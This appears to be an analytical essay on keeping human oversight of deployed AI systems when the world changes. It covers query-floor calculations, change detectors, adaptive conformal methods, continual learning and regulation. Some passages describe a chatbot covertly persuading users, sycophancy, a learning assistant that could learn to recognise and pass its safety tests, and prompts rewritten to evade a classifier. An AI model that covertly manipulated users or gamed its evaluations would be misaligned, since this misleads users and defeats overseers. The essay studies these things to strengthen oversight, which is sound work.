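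The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. On a question about a specific payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign's effect was equivalent to 1 percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance, and the open conversation's was equivalent to 21. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

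The main obstacle was that people rarely discussed anything relevant. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service, and the share rose to 60%. If the campaign had no effect on the other 40%, its effect on those it reached was about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore explains only part of the difference. The chatbot also mentioned the subject only in passing, at most once in a conversation.

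The comparison may somewhat overstate the effect of open persuasion, because the researchers measured it immediately. In a separate test, they told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly set up to favour it. Participants' opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift measured three weeks later was 0.101.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is good evidence about a company that wants to promote one policy in secret, but weaker evidence about sycophancy. Sycophancy reinforces what users already think about whatever subject they raise, so exposure is not an obstacle. In terms of the video example, b was close to zero for basic income, but it could be much larger for a user's opinion of their own marriage.

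The study could detect such a small effect only because it had a control group whose chatbot had no secret instructions. An operator that surveys only its own users has nothing to compare their answers with, and as a product spreads, it gets harder to find people it hasn't influenced.

### Does a capable system ever face a fixed world?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that self-caused change, which they call endogenous non-stationarity, is normal for any capable system that works among people, institutions and other AI systems. People change their habits in response to the system, organisations rewrite their rules, and rival algorithms retrain. They add that optimising harder on past data can be "self-undermining", meaning that a change that improves performance in training makes it worse in use.

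The formal argument divides the effect of such a change into a direct gain, if everyone else carries on as before, and an indirect loss, when they adapt. If a more aggressive pricing algorithm gains 1 unit directly and loses 0.4 from customers' reactions, its net gain is 0.6. If it loses 1.3 from their reactions, its net loss is 0.3. According to the proposition, optimisation undermines itself when others respond strongly enough and their responses hurt the system. This is true, but it doesn't establish how strong real responses are. People hardly responded in the persuasion experiment, and mutations in proteins don't respond to the models that predict them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that methods built for a fixed world will keep working in narrow domains.

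The requirement that responses hurt the system also excludes several of the paper's own examples. The paper reports that people who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps and that automatic text suggestions make people's writing more uniform, and it calls these signs of self-undermining. But a driver who can't find the way alone needs the navigation more, and uniform writing is easier to predict. The paper also cites pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without any agreement, but these increase the profits of the firms that use them. In all these cases other people are harmed while the system's measured performance holds steady or improves.

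Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system may be unable to predict how people will adapt to it, because no data exist on how the world responds to a system unlike any before it, people react to predictions about themselves, and there are too many interacting parties to model. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem partly addresses this problem by showing that retraining can reach a stable point without predicting the response. But the theorem assumes that the response is weak and follows a fixed rule, and a rival algorithm that is itself learning doesn't follow one.

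Capable systems sometimes face a fixed world, but where people can gain by adapting to a system, it is sensible to assume that the world will change. For oversight, the direction of people's response matters as much as its strength. Checks can find the errors that usually increase when people work against a system, but they won't reveal that people are adjusting to it, because its errors then fall.

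Some responses to a system increase harm and also keep the system's checks from detecting it. When patients at the invented pharmacy hide their side effects, more of them come to harm. The pharmacist who checks a sample of requests reads the same words as the system and approves them too, so agreement stays at 100% however many requests the pharmacist checks. Phoning a few of the patients would be more likely to reveal the problem.

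## Ways to keep or reopen oversight, and what they cost

An operator can find out about a change only from new information, such as a pharmacist's answer, a patient's phone call or a regulator's notice. The remedies differ in where this information comes from, what it takes to get it, and how many mistakes the system makes before it arrives.

### How high a query floor should be

The most direct remedy is a query floor. A short calculation, which doesn't come from the literature, gives the best minimum rate of checks under four assumptions:

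- With each new case, there is a probability λ that some familiar answers become wrong.
- A person checks each case with probability q before the decision takes effect, and each check costs c.
- Each wrong decision that nobody checks does harm h.
- The first check of an affected case reveals the change, and the operator corrects the system at once.

On average, 1/q − 1 affected cases go through before the first one that someone checks. The average loss per case is therefore

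cq + λh(1/q − 1).

A higher q raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest at q = √(λh/c), or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. The table applies this formula to the invented pharmacy, which gets 1,000 requests a month. A change happens once in 100,000 requests (λ = 0.00001), or about every eight years.

| Harm of a wrong decision, if a check costs 1 | Best rate of checks | Checks per month | Average wrong decisions per change |
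|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

The best rate is zero only if λ or h is zero. A rate that falls as 1/t, like the pharmacist's, is right only if the chance of a change falls as 1/t², so that a system ten times as old is a hundred times less likely to see one. A long period without a change is weak evidence that the chance falls this fast. Ten years without a change at the pharmacy, or 120,000 requests, are still compatible with a λ as high as 0.000025 at the 95% confidence level. In the first row of the table, that λ would make the best rate 1.6%.

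The estimate of λ doesn't have to be precise. If it is wrong by a factor of four, the rate is wrong by a factor of two and the loss is only about a quarter above the minimum. The best rate doesn't depend on the share of cases a change affects, but it does depend on how attentive the checker is. If the pharmacist notices only half of the wrong approvals, the best rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. A more expensive check lowers the best rate. If patients are hiding their side effects and a phone call costs four times as much as reading a request, the best rate of calls is 0.5%.

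Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also conclude that oversight has to continue, but for a different reason. In their model, a system's alignment is a number τ between 0 and 1 that changes at the rate

(1 − τ)V − τηG.

V is the human time spent on steering and verification, G is how far the work that AI agents can do exceeds the work that people have the resources to verify, and η is how strongly that gap causes drift. With constant verification, alignment settles at V/(V + ηG). If ηG is 0.1, alignment settles at 50% when V is 0.1 and at 83% when V is 0.5. If verification stops with ηG still at 0.1, alignment halves about every seven units of time.

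This decay is an assumption of the model rather than a measured result, and its cause is different from that of the changes at the pharmacy. If people had the resources to verify everything the agents do, G would be zero and the model would predict no drift, even if every dosing rule changed. The paper's warning about cheaper checks applies to both problems, because an AI that checks another AI may share its blind spots. At the pharmacy, a second model that learned the old dose limit would approve the same wrong prescriptions.

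### Forgetting old answers

A check helps only if the system acts on it. Plaut and colleagues' agent gave old and new answers equal weight, so when a rule changed at step 200,000, the agent took another 200,000 steps to act on the change. Designers can prevent this with a sliding window, which discards answers older than a set number of steps, or with discounting, which reduces the weight of every answer a little at each step.

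If that agent's weights depended only on the last 20,000 steps, that window would contain about 32 answers on the affected requests. The new rule would overtake the old one after about 10,000 steps, when it fitted more than half of those answers, and the number of wrong decisions would fall from about 10,000 to about 500. With a window of 2,000 steps, the agent would adapt ten times faster, but the window would contain only about three such answers, so one or two mistakes by the pharmacist could overturn a correct rule.

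Forgetting also discards answers that are still right. Suppose a dangerous combination of drugs appears once in 10,000 requests. At the agent's rate of random checks, a window of 20,000 steps has only about a 6% chance of containing an answer about it. If the agent also removes old cases from its store, the combination becomes unfamiliar and the agent asks about it, so forgetting leads to an extra query instead of a mistake. If it forgets only the weights, the old cases still make the combination look familiar, and the agent may act on a rule it no longer has evidence for.

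The right window depends on how often the world changes. For rewards between 0 and 1 and changes at a rate of r per step, Garivier and Moulines suggest a window of 2√(ln(1/r)/r) steps. That is about 2,100 steps for one change every 100,000 steps and about 170 for one every 1,000. If a designer expected the first rate but got the second, the window would usually span two changes and mix data from before and after each. Even with the right window, their bound on the average loss per step is proportional to √(r ln(1/r)), so it is about eight times higher at the second rate than at the first.

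### Betting against an unchanging world

Instead of forgetting all the time, a system can wait until a test shows that something has changed. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the classical tests make very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, need only exchangeability before it. Their test works like a gambler who bets that the data are not exchangeable:

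1. Give each checked case a score, such as the right answer minus the model's prediction.
2. Find the score's rank among all scores so far, as a fraction p between 0 and 1. If the cases are exchangeable, every value of p is equally likely.
3. Bet on p. A bet on high values multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5 + p, which is 1.4 if p is 0.9 and 0.6 if p is 0.1. The full method divides the capital among bets on high values, bets on low values and no bet.
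4. Raise an alarm when the capital, which starts at 1, reaches 100.

As long as the data are exchangeable, no bet makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends such tests for monitoring systems in use and sets the threshold at 1,000. This cuts the maximum chance of a false alarm to 0.1%, but detection takes only about 50% longer because the capital grows exponentially after a clear change.

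Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines. The median delay before an alarm ranged from 27 to 721 wines, depending on the model, the score and the type of alarm. With a random forest, a common type of model, the median delay was 70 wines when the score included the direction of the error and 222 when it did not.

These delays are measured in checked cases. At ten checks a month, 70 checks take seven months, during which the pharmacy handles 7,000 requests. The test is therefore more useful where answers to check against are plentiful but noisy than where one answer from a consistent pharmacist would be enough.

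The test detects a change more slowly after a long period without one, because the gambler's capital typically shrinks in the meantime, to about 10^(−17) after 10,000 cases. Since each bet can increase the capital by at most half, reaching 100 from there takes at least 109 cases, compared with 12 from the starting capital. Vovk and colleagues therefore switch to alarms based on how much the capital has grown since earlier points. An operator can set such an alarm so that false alarms come at least a million cases apart on average, but their timing varies widely. In simulations without any change, half of the first alarms came within 780,000 cases.

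An alarm can also come too late to work. The test ranks each new case among all the earlier ones, so cases from after the change gradually start to look normal. In some of the wine tests, the capital stopped growing for this reason.

### Detectors that need no human answers

The fastest alarms in the wine experiment, after 27 to 29 wines, came from a score that measured only how far each wine's chemistry was from the training data, without using quality. This score worked without human answers because red wines differ chemically from white ones. A similar score would not detect a regulator's change to a limit, because a request for 30 mg looks the same before and after the change.

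When the answers change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, anything a detector computes from the inputs also keeps the same distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this in tests in two domains, where none of its indirect measures changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a similar result for models that rank shares. No combination of error predictions computed from the inputs can detect a change in the answers alone better than chance, so more computing power or a better uncertainty estimate wouldn't help.

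*Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on the assumption that inputs and answers often change at the same time. This is often reasonable. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, for example, missing data accompanied the decline in accuracy. Such detectors are worth having because they are cheap and react quickly, but an operator who reduces human checks because the detectors raise no alarm is assuming that no change will affect the answers without also affecting the inputs.

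Even a detector with access to the right answers can miss a change if it tracks only the error rate. A new rule might correct 50 old mistakes and cause 50 new ones, so the rate would stay the same while different patients were harmed.

### Adjusting after every outcome

A conformal predictor with a fixed threshold covers fewer right answers when the scores shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for this by changing the error allowance after every case. For a target error rate of 10%, the allowance starts at 10%, falls by 0.9γ after each miss and rises by 0.1γ after each correct set, where γ is a step size. They use γ = 0.005, so a miss lowers the allowance by 0.45 percentage points, and nine correct sets in a row restore it.

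A lower allowance makes the prediction sets larger. If the allowance falls below zero, the set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss. This limits the total number of misses for any sequence of data, even one an adversary chose. After T cases, the error rate differs from 10% by at most 181/T, which is one percentage point after about 18,000 cases.

If every single-answer set at the pharmacy began to contain the wrong answer, the system would make 23 wrong decisions in a row and then refer about nine in ten requests to the pharmacist. In this worst case, the guarantee holds because the system leaves most decisions to pharmacists, which is sensible but requires enough of them to handle the extra requests.

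Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. The adaptive version kept coverage close to 90% over two-year periods for four stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They chose these stocks because a fixed allowance clearly failed on them. A larger step adapts faster but makes the sets fluctuate more, and the best step depends on how fast the data shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later version that doesn't require knowing the size of the shift.

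The guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can hide a dangerous change. In the earlier example, a lower dose limit changed the right answer for 5% of requests, and overall coverage fell to about 86%. The adaptive method brings it back to 90% by raising the threshold from 0.59 to about 0.64, which covers nearly 95% of the other requests. The right answer for the affected requests scores 0.95, above the new threshold, so the system sends more requests to the pharmacist but still approves the wrong dose for every affected patient.

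Keeping the average error rate very close to its target also has a drawback when nothing changes. A perfectly calibrated system with a 10% error rate makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases on average, but the number typically differs from that by about 30 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step corrects for this chance variation as well as for real problems, so its threshold never settles.

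Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that guarantee an average error within about T^(−β) of the target over T cases, on any data. They prove that if β is at most 1/2, such a method can still do about as well as ordinary conformal prediction on unchanging data. If β is above 1/2, its case-by-case errors in coverage add up to at least the order of T^β, instead of √T. Their own method uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the total number of errors is about to violate the guarantee. But a looser guarantee also allows longer runs of errors. With β = 1/2 and a constant of 1, a million cases can include 1,000 more errors than the target, and these could all come straight after a late change.

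### Adjusting when few outcomes are visible

Adaptive conformal inference requires the right answer after every decision, which is the supervision designers wanted to avoid. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a version for outcomes that are visible only some of the time. It increases the step as the chance of seeing an outcome falls, and keeps the long-run average error rate on target in expectation. If that chance were at a floor of 1%, each observed outcome would count a hundred times as much. One observed miss would then lower the error allowance by 45 percentage points at the original step size, so the operator would have to choose a much smaller step size and accept a slower response.

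In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) describe a system that either acts or requests the right answer, and gets no feedback on whether its own decisions were correct. In a run of T cases, it requests answers at random with probability T^(−1/3), which is 1% for a million cases, and uses them to estimate how well each of several thresholds would have done. With 32 thresholds, the expected coverage over a million cases is at most 4.7 percentage points below the level the operator chose. Skalse and colleagues also prove that varying the query rate cannot improve the worst-case result, although it may help when the data have some structure.

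The test used a classifier that sorts prompts to a language model into one safe category and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was trained on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 79% on those to 59% on prompts that people or programs had rewritten to evade it. The method requested about 5% of the correct answers and did only somewhat worse than adaptive conformal inference, which used all of them. But the sets of categories it predicted were large. With 64 thresholds and a target of 75%, they averaged three of the 14 categories and contained the right one 72% of the time.

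The result doesn't show that checks can safely become rarer in a changing world, even though T^(−1/3) goes to zero as runs get longer, because its guarantee is an average over the whole run. In a run of a million cases, the shortfall of 4.7 points amounts to 47,000 cases, most of which could be wrong decisions after a late change. The proof also assumes that the cases don't react to the system, so it doesn't cover users who learn which wording gets past the classifier.

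### Letting the system keep learning

Stopping a system from learning at deployment may seem odd if the world keeps changing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward signal and its environment is too complex to master in advance. They list four sources of change: the system's own actions, outside events, new goals, and situations that never came up in training.

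One example is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers update it every 1.5 to 2 hours, based on how people respond to its suggestions. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often. Another example is Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers, which learns from each match and added over $30 million a year in revenue. Lyft first alternated between the old and new systems to compare their effects.

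These cases are good evidence that continual learning can work at scale, but they are unusually favourable. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion with a keystroke, and the system receives that rejection at once. At the pharmacy, a reward for each completed renewal would not reflect a new dose limit. Behdin and colleagues restrict their argument to settings where the reward can be trusted, and warn that average reward can be misleading where failures are irreversible. Users' approval can't always be trusted as a reward, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed.

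The main objection is that a system that learns in use is no longer the system that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually refuses less, although nobody has attacked it. The same weights store its skills and its safety training, so learning new skills can overwrite the safety training. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because the assistant could also learn to recognise and pass the tests.

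Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and that both are risky. This is true, but fixed and learning systems need different checks. With a fixed system, an operator has to watch for changes in the world, while a learning system can also change by itself. A system that updates every two hours goes through 84 versions in a week, so a week-long safety evaluation describes a version that went out of use days earlier.

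The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests some remedies, none fully developed. Developers could log every update, keep the parts of a model that implement safety separate from the parts that learn, or retest a model whenever it differs too much from the version that evaluators approved. But the size of a change is a poor measure of its danger. Changing 20 mg to 40 mg in one answer might barely alter the model, while learning a new programming language could alter it a lot. A fixed model would also never trigger a retest, however much the world around it changes.

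### Rules for systems already in use

During 2026, the UK, the EU and the US each moved more of their oversight of medical AI from a single approval to monitoring in real-world use, according to *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026). Harvey warns that a model's performance can decline unnoticed for months, and that monitoring will help only if authorities enforce and fund it.

In the United States, a manufacturer applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device can include a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make later, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This makes it easier to update an outdated model, but only in ways that someone foresaw. A Bayesian agent's list of hypotheses has the same weakness.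 With a change control plan, though, an unforeseen change leads to a new application instead of a wrong answer, provided the manufacturer notices the change.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. It also lets a system that keeps learning change within limits the provider set out in the original assessment. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

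AI developers have also written triggers for new assessments into their safety frameworks. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a gain in capability equivalent to using four times as much computing power in training, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. A trigger based on capability is useful when the main danger is a stronger model, but not when the model stays the same and people start using it for something more dangerous. Reviews at fixed intervals cover both cases, but if they happen every six months, a change goes unexamined for three months on average.

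### When the first error is irreversible

Windows, detectors, adaptive thresholds and post-market monitoring usually respond only after the system has made some mistakes. A query floor can prevent the first mistake, but only if the person happens to check that case. With a floor of 1%, the first patient affected by a new dose limit has a 99% chance of getting the wrong dose. Checking every decision before it takes effect avoids this, as long as the checker knows the right answer. A good familiarity test can also catch new kinds of cases in time, but not familiar cases whose right answer has changed. A regulator's notice can prevent mistakes on those if someone enters it into the system before the new rule takes effect.

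Holding decisions for a while also makes a small number of checks more effective. Suppose the pharmacy sends out medicines once a week, and the pharmacist checks a random 10% of the week's approvals before they leave. If 12 of the approvals are wrong because of a new rule, the sample has about a 72% chance of including at least one, and the pharmacist can then stop them all. If each medicine left as soon as it was approved, the same rate of checking would have only a 10% chance of stopping the first wrong one. However, holding the medicines makes patients wait up to a week, which is acceptable for some medicines but not others.

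An operator can also reserve full checks for irreversible actions. On Anthropic's public interface, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, so checking all of them would take fewer checks than checking at least 1% of all actions. But the system has to recognise these actions beforehand, and which actions are irreversible can change. If a company stops keeping backups, deleting a file becomes permanent, although the command looks the same.
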